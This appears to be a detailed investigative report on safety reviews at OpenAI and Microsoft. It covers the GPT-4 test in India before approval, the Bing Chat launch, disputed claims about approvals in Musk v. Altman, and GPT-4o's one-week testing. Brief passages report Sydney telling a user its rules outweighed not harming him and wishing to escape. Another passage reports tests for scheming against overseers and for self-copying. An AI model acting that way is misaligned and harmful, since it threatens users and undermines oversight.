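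The New Yorker's investigation, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, agrees with this account. Madhyamam's summary of it names the director as Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who sat on the board from 2018 to 2023. It also quotes Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying the incident was "kind of completely ignored". Farrow and Marantz drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents, but McCauley, or people close to her, may be the source of both accounts, which would make them less independent than they look.

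The accounts differ on OpenAI's role in the test. According to Madhyamam, OpenAI had advised against it and Microsoft went ahead without clearance. But in thezvi's *OpenAI #12* (2025), a commentary on Hagey's article, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, "allowed" Microsoft to run the test.

Madhyamam also reports that OpenAI's leadership did not know about the test at the time. This is hard to reconcile with the complaint that Altman kept it from the board, because he could not have disclosed a test he hadn't heard of. Perhaps OpenAI's staff gave the advice, nobody told the leaders that Microsoft had ignored it, and Altman found out before the board meeting. He may instead have found out afterwards, in which case his silence at the meeting was innocent. None of these accounts gives the date he found out, and neither Windows Central nor Madhyamam reports any reply from him on this point.

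Business Today's *Inside Sam Altman’s OpenAI ouster* (2025), another summary of Hagey's book, calls the test the first time GPT-4 ran outside OpenAI's controlled environment, although Nathan Labenz, the red teamer who criticised OpenAI's review, had been using GPT-4 as a customer since August 2022. OpenAI had chosen to show him the model, however, whereas in the test another company offered it to the users of a search engine.

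In November 2023 the directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Hagey lists Altman's silence about India among their grievances, along with a dispute over which GPT-4 features the DSB had approved.

### The testimony of May 2026

The India test came up in federal court in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing Altman and OpenAI of abandoning the organisation's charitable mission. Musk's lawyers called Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024. She testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the DSB evaluated it, as reported in TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026).

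Campbell did not think the model itself had posed a huge risk. She objected that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", with safety processes that people reliably follow.

Her account carries the most weight because she gave it under oath and worked at OpenAI when the test took place. Although Musk's side had called her, she played down the danger and conceded, under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI. But it is unclear how she learned of the test, and she may have been repeating what colleagues told her.

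Her view of the risk is plausible. Outside testers working in the same months mostly found that GPT-4 gave limited help with weapons and hacking, and the known complaints from India are about insults and wrong facts. But the testing was still under way when Microsoft ran the model in India, so nobody could yet be confident of that result. If the testers had later discovered something dangerous, people in India might already have had access to it. A rule that requires approval first is meant to prevent that, and breaking it isn't excused because GPT-4 turned out to be fairly harmless.

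In *OpenAI #12*, thezvi takes the harm more seriously. He argues that transcripts of Sydney's conversations entered the data on which developers train later models, so that deploying it "plausibly had permanent effects on all future AIs". This claim has some support. In August 2024 a Twitter user showed that a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 could imitate Sydney ranting about a journalist. But the argument is stronger against the public launch in February 2023 than against the India test. The journalist's encounter with Sydney came after the launch, which led to many published transcripts, while the test left a forum thread that hardly anyone read for three months.

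The court also played parts of a video deposition by McCauley that day, but this testimony is less useful. *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* (2026), a Business Insider report, reports her saying that Altman misled colleagues about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review before its launch in India. In the other accounts, the India test took place in 2022 and the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, in 2023, so the reporter probably combined two separate events.

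David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified as an expert on nonprofit organisations. Musk's lawyer asked him about complaints that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 without the required review. Schizer answered that if a chief executive withholds such information from the board, "it's a big problem". But Piedmont Exedra reported that the lawyer had asked him to assume the facts. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour. His answer was about what a board should expect from its chief executive, and is not evidence of what happened in India.

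### What Microsoft told the British government

In October 2023, about a year after the test, Microsoft told the British government in its paper for the UK AI Safety Summit that GPT-4 had gone through the DSB's review. That can be true even though Microsoft ran the model in India without approval, because the review could have come afterwards.

But the same paper places the review before a model's first release or "downstream deployment". Giving Indian users GPT-4 through Bing looks like a downstream deployment, and Microsoft did it before the DSB had approved the model. Officials who read the two sentences together would reasonably have concluded that nobody outside the companies and their chosen testers had used GPT-4 before the DSB approved it. Microsoft did not mention India in its description of the DSB or its account of the Bing Chat launch.

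Microsoft could argue that a small trial is not a deployment, but it is not known to have done so. In June 2024, the obvious time to make that argument, the company instead denied that the trial had used GPT-4. Companies often test unfinished features on a fraction of their users, and sending every trial to a joint board would slow down ordinary work. But the users in this trial were members of the public who reportedly did not know what they were using.

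### The launch of Bing Chat

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft opened a limited preview of Bing Chat, five weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4. *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* (Business Standard, 2023), which summarises a June 2023 Wall Street Journal article, reports that OpenAI warned Microsoft about the risks of building a search chatbot on the unreleased GPT-4. *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing’s bizarre AI responses* (Tom Warren, The Verge, 2023) reports that OpenAI urged Microsoft to go slowly to avoid inaccurate and unpredictable answers.

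Microsoft had commercial reasons to hurry. OpenAI had given it only a few weeks' notice of ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022 while Microsoft was starting to build OpenAI's models into Bing. Some Microsoft employees worried that ChatGPT would draw attention away from the new Bing. Others thought Microsoft could learn from how the public used ChatGPT, which was a reason to wait a little. Microsoft launched the new Bing just over two months after ChatGPT came out.

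Microsoft did do some safety work for the launch. It told the British government that it had tested the underlying model extensively with OpenAI, and that a team of experts had then run many rounds of red teaming on Bing Chat. Other testers had used it as ordinary customers would, looking for harm that could arise without an attack. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote at the time that researchers, policy experts and engineers had together studied the possible harms and built new ways to measure them.

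The preview still went badly. In a conversation with Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, the chatbot called itself Sydney, said it wanted to escape the search engine, and told him that it loved him and that he was not happily married. It told a user who had published its hidden instructions that its rules mattered more than not harming him. It also made mistakes in ordinary search tasks, including when Microsoft showed journalists how it summarised financial reports.

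Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". He had a point, because a tester who asks a few questions at a time could miss problems that appear in long sessions. Roose's conversation lasted two hours, and Jordi Ribas, who ran search and AI at Microsoft, wrote that very long sessions could confuse the model.

Microsoft had also tested Sydney outside the lab, on users in India, and at least one of them had reported the same kind of hostility on Microsoft's forum eleven weeks before the launch. If that report was genuine, the test exposed the problem and Microsoft missed it. Parakhin's comment that there had been no complaints fits this explanation. Missing the report would make the bypass look worse, because companies usually justify testing a product on a small group of the public by saying they will learn from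 what goes wrong.

Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* (2023) reported that Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges within about ten days of the launch. Microsoft also made the chatbot end the conversation when someone asked about its feelings. Some users complained that the chatbot was now useless, and Microsoft later raised the limit in steps to thirty. It kept the preview open throughout. The staged release did some good, since a limited number of people had access when the trouble began. But Microsoft could have set a limit before the launch, and the slower start that OpenAI reportedly wanted would have given it time to find out that it needed one.

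It is unclear whether the DSB approved Bing Chat. Microsoft told the British government that GPT-4 had gone through the DSB but gave no date, and its account of the Bing Chat launch describes testing and safeguards but no DSB decision. OpenAI's warning does not settle the question, because OpenAI could have advised Microsoft to slow down even if their joint board approved the launch, and the Journal's account, as summarised, does not connect the warning to the DSB. On present evidence, Microsoft overrode OpenAI's advice on Bing Chat, but only the India test can be called a bypass of the board.

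### What is still unknown

- **The number of users.** There is no public figure for how many people in India used GPT-4, or for how long. A few hundred users for a week would be a much smaller lapse than a large share of Bing's Indian users for several months.
- **The snapshot.** Warren and Trahan refer only to an early version. In the autumn of 2022, OpenAI had both the version of GPT-4 that would help Labenz with anything and versions with unfinished safeguards. Microsoft may have added filters of its own in Bing, so even the name of the snapshot would not fully settle what Indian users could get from it.
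- **The person who decided.** Nobody has publicly named the Microsoft manager who approved the test. It is also unclear whether that person knew the DSB had to approve it first, or whether Microsoft's own product review had covered it.
- **Later approval.** Microsoft's admission that it used the model "prior to safety approval", in Warren and Trahan's words, implies that approval eventually came. The date is not public. If the DSB approved GPT-4 while the test was running, the bypass was short. If it did so only in 2023, Microsoft may have run the whole test without approval.
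- **The consequences.** Hilton's remark suggests that there were few, but it is one person's impression. Neither company has published an investigation of the test or a change of rules that followed from it.
- **OpenAI's answer to the letter.** It is not publicly known whether OpenAI replied to Warren and Trahan by 22 August 2024 or later. Their request for a list of every bypass would show whether India was an isolated case.

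## Were OpenAI's board and staff told correctly which releases had been approved?

Sam Altman probably gave OpenAI's board and staff incorrect information about approvals on two occasions. In late 2022 he reportedly told the directors that the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) had approved three new features for GPT-4, when it had approved only one. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said under oath that in 2023 Altman told her, incorrectly, that the company's lawyers had excused a new model from the DSB's review. There is decent evidence that both statements were wrong, but it is much less clear whether Altman knew that when he made them.

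Both episodes came up in Elon Musk's lawsuit, Musk v. Altman, and much of the detail comes from depositions, which are sworn testimony taken before trial. Tasha McCauley, one of the four directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023, agreed in her deposition that six incidents had counted against him. Heath (2026) published the exchange in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*. Three incidents involved the DSB: the GPT-4 features, the new model, and Microsoft's test in India without the DSB's approval. The other three were Altman's failure to tell the directors about the launch of ChatGPT, his stalling on adding a safety expert to the board, and a remark about another director that he allegedly attributed to McCauley.

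### Three features of GPT-4

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Keach Hagey's book about Altman, dates the first episode to the winter of 2022. Altman told the directors that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Helen Toner, a director who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University, later learned that the DSB had approved only one.

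IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* (2026) quotes a thread about the same episode by Ronan Farrow of The New Yorker. In his version, Toner asked for the documentation and found that the DSB had not approved "the most controversial features".

The two versions agree if the DSB had passed the mildest of the three features. But Farrow's quoted words give no number, so they would also fit a longer list on which most features had passed. McCauley's deposition supports the figure of three only weakly, because the lawyer questioning her supplied the number. She replied, "Yes, that was a factor," agreeing that the episode had influenced the directors. The lawyer did not ask her to describe the features or the approvals from memory.

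Neither McCauley's answer nor the summary of Hagey's book identifies the three features, so it is hard to judge how much was at stake. The word "controversial" suggests that people at OpenAI had already disagreed about them. If so, the directors had a particular reason to want to know what the DSB had decided.

If the DSB had refused the two unapproved features, Altman told the directors the opposite of what had happened. If it was still reviewing them, he may have reported an approval he expected. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so there was still time to finish the reviews before the launch. It is unclear from these accounts whether the DSB later approved the two features or OpenAI released them without its approval.

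Altman might also have made an honest mistake. A member of his staff could have told him that everything had passed, or he could have taken approval of one feature for approval of all three. Toner's deposition gives this explanation some support, because people can disagree in good faith about what a loosely run review approved. She compared building AI models to alchemy and described the DSB's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to courtroom reporting in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). However, Toner got her answer by asking for the papers, and Altman could have looked at them before he spoke.

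Toner had made a more general version of this complaint in May 2024, before Hagey's account appeared. She said on a podcast that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes, according to the South China Morning Post's *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman*. Silicon UK quotes her as saying this happened "on multiple occasions".

The directors nevertheless kept Altman in his job for most of another year. Toner explained that Altman could always give an "innocuous-sounding" reason why a problem was minor or a misunderstanding, according to *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024). Her explanation is plausible here because a single wrong statement about approvals is easy to excuse. It implies that the directors came to see the episode as serious partly because of what happened later.

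Board members were also used to hearing things late. Toner testified that she found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised that nobody had told her. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the whole board had "voiced extreme concern" about that launch, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis works for Musk's Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so she is hardly a neutral witness, but Toner and McCauley gave similar accounts of the launch.

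### GPT-4 Turbo and the lawyers

The jury watched Murati's recorded deposition on 6 May 2026. She testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had determined that a new model did not need to go to the DSB. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No" (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*).

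Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel, and found what she called "misalignment" between him and Altman, meaning that they were telling her different things. According to TechCrunch's *Sam Altman firing drama detailed in new book excerpt*, Hagey's account is that the company's top lawyer denied having said what Altman claimed.

Peters's report of Murati's testimony doesn't name the model, but McCauley's deposition identifies it as GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4's successor. A lawyer asked McCauley about Altman's "misrepresentation" that the legal department had told him the model did not need the DSB's review. She agreed that this was one of the incidents and added that "we saw screenshots to that effect". The New Yorker also identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*, a news report from the trial.

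It was reasonable to ask whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review, since GPT-4 had already been through the DSB. A lawyer could have argued either that GPT-4 Turbo was an update to an approved model or that it was a new model with its own risks. Someone in the legal department may have made a tentative comment about this, and Altman may have taken it as a decision.

Kwon's reported denial doesn't rule that out, because he may have meant only that he hadn't given a final answer. Altman may also have spoken to another lawyer. Murati concluded that Altman's statement was false by comparing what he told her with what Kwon told her, not from witnessing a conversation between Altman and the legal department. Her account is good evidence that the legal department had not cleared the model, but weaker evidence that Altman made the clearance up.

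Murati saw the incident as part of a habit. She testified that her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". If she is right, an innocent misunderstanding is less likely, though the habit wouldn't prove what happened in this case.

Murati had some reasons to be fair to Altman. She testified that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive, and that she pressed the directors for a fuller justification when they dismissed him. She called her criticism "completely management related". But she now runs Thinking Machines Lab, a competitor of OpenAI, and her part in the dismissal was complicated. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, described the exhibits in a subheading as confusing for Murati's "own story", though the confusion seems to concern her changing position on the dismissal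 more than her conversation with Kwon.

### Did GPT-4 Turbo go through the DSB?

Murati says that after finding that Kwon and Altman disagreed, she made sure the model went through the DSB, to be safe. If so, Altman's statement did not lead to the model skipping the DSB, because she checked the statement first.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, gave the court a different account, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one, according to Piedmont Exedra. Murati's version deserves more weight because she was describing, under oath, something she had arranged herself, while Molo was setting out what he hoped to prove. She also had little reason to invent a review that made Altman's statement less harmful.

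Still, her reported testimony doesn't include the date or result of the review. The DSB might have approved GPT-4 Turbo before the launch, approved it with conditions, or still been reviewing it when customers got access. The DSB's records would show which of these happened and when it considered each of the three GPT-4 features.

### How the directors found out

Murati's complaint reached the directors in the autumn of 2023, partly through Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he testified that he had discussed his concerns with the three independent directors, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, and that one or all of them then asked him to collect supporting screenshots. He produced a 52-page memo, which opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Farrow's figure of about 70 pages covers Sutskever's memos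 on both Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

Some of the screenshots came from Murati's Slack, the messaging service that OpenAI's staff used. McCauley's evidence about GPT-4 Turbo may therefore also come from Murati, so their testimony shouldn't count as two independent confirmations. But the screenshots date from 2023, so they don't depend on what anyone remembered when the lawyers took depositions two years later. A message from Kwon would be strong evidence of what he told Murati, but weaker evidence of what he or his colleagues had told Altman beforehand, unless that conversation was also in writing.

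Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before the dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, so he was not detached when he collected the messages. A memo written to support a dismissal will naturally leave out messages that make the chief executive look better.

The New Yorker reported that Murati sent her own memos to Altman and the directors soon after the disagreement over GPT-4 Turbo, and that the directors decided to dismiss him soon after that. They voted on 16 November 2023. The directors have not said that this disagreement finally prompted the dismissal, although the timing suggests it did. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause", and that the pattern involved Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Andrew Marantz, Farrow's co-author, likewise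 told WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* that their investigation found no single piece of conclusive evidence.

### What Altman and OpenAI have said

Altman testified on 12 May 2026 and rejected the claim that he was dishonest. He told the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, Associated Press, 2026).

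Molo opened his cross-examination by asking whether Altman was completely trustworthy. Altman said he believed he was, and that the jury should believe his testimony. He said he typically told the truth but had occasionally lied. When Molo asked whether people had repeatedly called him deceptive and a liar, Altman answered, "I have heard people say that." The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, recorded the exchange. Molo also cited testimony from seven former OpenAI officials that Altman wasn't trustworthy, according to DW.

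These questions were about Altman's character, and his quoted answers don't address what he told the directors about GPT-4 or Murati about GPT-4 Turbo. Seven people's low opinion of him can't establish either point. More useful questions would have been who in the legal department had cleared GPT-4 Turbo, and what he had relied on when he told the directors about the three features.

His other replies are also general. IBTimes UK reports that The New Yorker printed several denials from him and that he disputed, or did not recall, several of the events in its investigation. When The Verge asked why the directors had lost trust in him, he said it would be "a better question for them". OpenAI did not respond when Fortune asked about Toner's accusations in May 2024. It has dismissed Musk's lawsuit as sour grapes, but that does not address Murati's or Toner's claims.

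Farrow, who spoke to Altman repeatedly, offers an explanation between deliberate deception and simple error. He doesn't think Altman is especially Machiavellian, and says Altman talked about being a people pleaser and the trouble this had caused. Murati similarly testified that Altman told people what they wanted to hear. A chief executive with that habit might reassure worried directors by telling them that features had passed, or tell a busy executive that her model didn't need another review. This would misinform them as badly as a deliberate plan to evade the DSB.

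### David Schizer's opinion and the verdict

The jury also heard from David Schizer, the nonprofit expert Musk's side had hired. As with the India test, Molo gave him facts to assume and asked how a well-run nonprofit would respond. It was up to the jury to decide whether those facts were true.

Molo asked Schizer to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said it didn't need one. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe, because safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission. His opinion is sensible, but it doesn't show that either thing happened, and Murati's testimony contradicts the claim that the model was released without a review. His objection to the false statement still holds, because a board should not tolerate a chief executive who misinforms colleagues about a safety review, even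 if one of them catches the error in time.

TechCrunch quotes Schizer as saying that "if something needs to be subject to safety review, it needs to happen". But the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo was about whether the model needed a review, which Schizer couldn't settle. A lawyer for Microsoft, which Musk was also suing, objected that Schizer knew nothing about AI technology. Schizer replied that he didn't need to know about it to judge what directors owe a nonprofit. He was right, but a judgment about directors' duties can't fill in the missing facts about the DSB.

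Tabios (2026) reported on 19 May, in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, that the jury had rejected Musk's $150 billion suit. Musk was suing over OpenAI's change from a nonprofit into a for-profit business, so the verdict does not clear Altman of misreporting the approvals. A juror could have believed everything Murati and Toner said about the DSB and still found that Musk had no valid claim. The depositions therefore remain sworn but disputed evidence, and the verdict is not a finding for either side on these two episodes.

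### Why a false report of approval is worse than a missing review

When a company skips a review, the people who expected to take part can notice. The DSB's staff would have seen no files on the model, and a director who asked how the review had gone would have got no answer. They may still stay silent, but they have the information they need to object.

A false report of approval keeps the people who could act on a missing approval from knowing about it. OpenAI's directors could dismiss the chief executive, and they could have asked him to hold back the two GPT-4 features until the DSB had considered them. They had no reason to do so while they believed the DSB had approved them. Murati could send GPT-4 Turbo for review, but she would have had no reason to if she had accepted that the lawyers had exempted it. The DSB couldn't correct the mistake unless it knew what Altman had told the others.

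This applies even if Altman made honest mistakes, such as misreading a message, because the directors would have been just as wrong about GPT-4. McCauley testified that the directors' job was to oversee the business, and that they did not have "a high degree of confidence" in the information they were getting.

Both errors came to light because someone checked with a source other than Altman. Toner asked for the DSB's documents, and Murati asked Kwon. A part-time director can't check every statement a chief executive makes, and an executive preparing a launch has good reasons to accept an answer that saves time. OpenAI could have made such errors much easier to catch by having the DSB send its decisions directly to the directors and to the executive in charge of each launch.

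## What happened when GPT-4o was tested in a single week?

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, after running its final tests for catastrophic risk in a single week. The company and its critics agree on how long the tests took, but not on whether a week was enough. A longer test would probably have led to the same decision, because staff expected the model to pass and the results OpenAI later published were mostly far from the company's limits. But OpenAI had also planned the launch so that a bad result could change which version it released without changing the launch date.

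Most of what is known about the week comes from a July 2024 Washington Post article, which Maine's Sun Journal reprinted. GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to use its Preparedness Framework, then five months old. In 2023 the company had also promised the White House that it would test new models rigorously.

### Who told the Post what

Three people, speaking anonymously for fear of retaliation, told the Post that some members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressured to rush the new tests to meet a May launch date that the company's leaders had set. One said, "We basically failed at the process." The "we" suggests that this person worked at OpenAI, but the Post describes all three only as familiar with the matter, so they may have run the tests themselves or heard about them from colleagues.

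A member of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, also spoke to the Post anonymously. The Post calls him a representative, so OpenAI probably approved the interview. He said one week had been enough to complete the tests, but he called the timing "squeezed" and said the team was rethinking its whole approach. His account of events deserves weight because he helped plan the tests and some of what he admitted was embarrassing for his employer. His opinion on whether the tests were good enough deserves less weight because he was judging his own team's work.

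OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, was the only one of the five to speak under her own name. She said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She also said OpenAI had committed to allowing more time in future.

Nobody in the article disputes that the evaluations took one week, that the schedule strained staff, or that OpenAI should do it differently next time. The team member said a week was enough to complete the tests, which is a weaker claim than saying it was enough to find any danger. A team can finish every test on its list and still have no time to repeat an odd result or investigate something the list left out. The anonymous critic complained about the process but did not say the model was dangerous, so the critic and the team member could both be right.

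The Post also reported that employees had complained about the compressed schedule. Many expected GPT-4o to pass but were dismayed that OpenAI treated its new protocol as an afterthought.

The article quotes two former employees, but their remarks are weaker evidence about this week. Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on the control of future AI systems, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", but he was describing several years at the company. William Saunders, a research engineer, spoke of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date, but he had resigned in February, before the tests. Their remarks suggest that OpenAI had hurried before.

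### From the April talks to the launch party

The preparedness team member told the Post that he had spoken with company leaders, including Mira Murati, in April because he realised that time would be tight. They agreed on a "fallback plan". If the evaluations turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

This plan let OpenAI launch in May even if the preparedness team reported a serious problem with the later version, because the company could release the earlier, tested version instead. But the plan was less safe than it sounds, because two versions of one model share most of their training. If the later version had shown a dangerous ability, the team would have needed more time than it had to find out whether the earlier one had it too and the first tests had missed it.

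A few weeks before the launch, the team began "dry runs" of the tests to have "all systems go the moment we have the model". So the team was still waiting for the final version, and the single week was the time between its arrival and a launch date that OpenAI's leaders had already chosen. Rehearsing could help the team use that week better, but to give them more time, OpenAI would have had to finish the model sooner or launch it later.

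The team also booked human evaluators in several cities so that they could start as soon as the model was ready. The process cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Some of the evaluators may have been needed for work like OpenAI's biological test, which compared how well experts and novices answered questions with and without GPT-4o's help. The bookings and rehearsals are evidence that OpenAI did not simply improvise.

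The team then warned the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) that it would have little time to analyse the results. This may have been the worst effect of the schedule, because testers can divide up the tests and work in parallel, but each member of the SAG has to read and think about the same results. It isn't publicly known whether the group had days or hours.

Before testing began, OpenAI invited employees to a party at one of its San Francisco offices to celebrate the new model. One of the Post's sources complained that the company had planned the party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". The invitations are good evidence that the company regarded the date as settled, but they don't prove that it would have ignored a bad result, because the fallback plan also included a launch.

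The review was short, but nothing in the Post's article suggests that OpenAI skipped or overruled it. Neither the preparedness team nor the SAG is reported to have advised against the launch.

### The system card of August 2024

OpenAI published the GPT-4o system card on 8 August 2024, 87 days after the launch. It shows that a good deal of testing took place outside the single week. More than 100 outside red teamers, who came from 29 countries and together spoke 45 languages, worked on the model from early March to late June. By launch day they had worked for roughly ten weeks and had about six left.

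OpenAI gives no dates for the four phases of testing, so outsiders can't tell which had finished by 13 May. The last phase, on the iPhone app, probably came late, because the testers used the speech feature.

OpenAI's red teaming continued for weeks after the release. Every phase used versions of GPT-4o that could speak, but the version released in May produced only text, so much of the work after 13 May was on a feature that the public didn't yet have. OpenAI says it also evaluated GPT-4o's handling of text and images and found no risks beyond those it had already described for GPT-4.

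Held told the Post that OpenAI had held back some features "initially to continue our safety work". The main one was Advanced Voice Mode, the speech feature. In July, The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* reported that it would not arrive until the autumn because safety tests were still under way. The delay is better read as a sign of caution than as a further sign of OpenAI's rush, which is how the article presented it. OpenAI caused the confusion, though, by announcing the feature before testing it. When OpenAI published the system card, Advanced Voice Mode was still in a limited alpha, an early trial with few users, and the company had instructed the model not to sing at all. Outside red teamers were also still testing the version for software developers.

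OpenAI writes that it ran its catastrophic-risk evaluations throughout training, "including a final sweep before model launch". That final sweep is probably the week the Post described, which would mean the week covered the last round of one kind of test, on the final model. This fits the fallback plan, which depended on the team having tested an earlier version.

OpenAI reports separate findings from only two outside organisations, METR and Apollo Research. Both sets of findings are reassuring, but the organisations reviewed GPT-4o after the launch, so OpenAI did not have their results when it decided to release the model. METR, which measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks by themselves, gave GPT-4o 86 tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general research, and found no significant increase in ability over GPT-4. Apollo Research tested for scheming, which it defines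 as an AI system gaming the people or tools that oversee it to reach a goal. It thought GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming.

Readers still have to rely on OpenAI's own account for most of this. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, told the Post that outsiders have "no meaningful assurances" that companies follow their own policies. There are also two versions of the card with the same date but different figures. In one, GPT-4o avoided unsafe answers in 95 percent of text tests and 93 percent of audio tests. In OpenAI's web version, the figures are 99 and 100 percent.

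### How close the model came to the limit

Under the first version of the framework, a model's overall rating was its highest rating in any of the four risk categories, and OpenAI could not release a model rated above medium with safeguards in place.

| Risk | What OpenAI found | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | With ten attempts at each of 172 hacking challenges, GPT-4o solved 19 percent of those at high-school level, none at university level and 1 percent at professional level | Low |
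| Biological threats | It scored 69 percent on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and fixing failed steps | Low |
| Autonomy | It failed all 100 trials of copying itself and gathering resources, though it managed some of the steps | Low |
| Persuasion by text | It changed political opinions more than professional human writers did in three of twelve comparisons, but not overall | Medium, marginally |
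| Persuasion by voice | Its conversations shifted opinions 65 percent as much as human ones, and its audio clips 78 percent as much | Low |

The SAG recommended an overall rating of medium because of the persuasion result for text. Only a high rating in one of the four categories would have blocked the release. The cybersecurity and autonomy results were far below that. Persuasion was closer, but OpenAI says it only just crossed from low into medium.

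However, the ratings come from an August document and may not exactly match what OpenAI's leaders saw in May. The voice study surveyed more than 3,800 people in the US about their opinions and followed up a week later, so it could hardly have fit into a single week of testing. OpenAI may have run it earlier on a snapshot or after the text launch, and either would have been reasonable, since the public didn't have the voice feature. But the card doesn't date the studies or list the scores that the SAG saw before 13 May. If OpenAI's view of the persuasion risk changed over the summer, we couldn't tell from the final ratings.

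Persuasion is also hard to test before release, even with more time. When OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that this was a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. An AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI, who asked not to be named, defended the change, partly because such risks are difficult to evaluate in advance. If he is right, a few more weeks of testing might have taught OpenAI little about persuasion, the category in which GPT-4o did worst.

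### The lawsuits over ChatGPT

The testing week drew public attention again in August 2025, when the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI and Altman. The family says ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, encouraged him and helped him plan his death. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported their claim that Altman brought the launch forward to compete with Google and that this "made proper safety testing impossible".

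In their *First Amended Complaint*, the family's lawyers allege that Altman learned in the spring of 2024 that Google would present its new Gemini model on 14 May. They say that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later that year, but that Altman moved the launch to 13 May and personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming. Lawyers repeated this account in other suits from November 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*, and in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026).

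The repetition adds little evidence because the lawyers rely heavily on the same press coverage. The Raine complaint attributes the one-week figure to "reports", and Tech Policy Press traced the complaint's detail about the party to the Post. The claims about Google and Altman's personal role go beyond the Post's article, which reports only that OpenAI's leaders set the date and that employees complained.

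Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) also attaches quotations to the wrong model. The case, brought by her mother, concerns Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer who died in July 2025. The complaint quotes a source as saying OpenAI had "more thorough safety testing when it was less important", as if the remark were about GPT-4o. According to TechBriefly (2025), it came from a person testing o3, a later model.

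| Claim in the lawsuits | Support for it |
|---|---|
| The tests took one week | The Sun Journal reprint, in which OpenAI's own team member agrees |
| Party invitations went out before testing began | The same article |
| OpenAI had planned to launch later in 2024 | The complaints name no source |
| Altman chose 13 May to get ahead of Google | The complaints name no source, though the dates fit |
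| Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time | The complaints name no source; the Post reported complaints from staff but not who rejected them |
| Testers called the shortened testing "reckless" | A remark about o3, not GPT-4o |

The Google claim is plausible, because a launch one day before a rival's event is unlikely to be an accident and companies often time announcements this way. But OpenAI could have picked the day to upstage Google without bringing the launch forward by months, and only a change of months would explain the lost testing time. Any change of date must have come by the April talks, because the preparedness team already knew then that time would be short. OpenAI's launch plans from early 2024 would settle the matter, and the lawsuits may eventually make them public.

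The Carrier lawyers also contrast the one week for GPT-4o with more than six months for GPT-4. This overstates the difference, because the six months covered all the safety work on GPT-4, including retraining, and the week covered only a final round of tests. It would be fairer to compare GPT-4's six months with the roughly ten weeks of red teaming that GPT-4o had before its launch.

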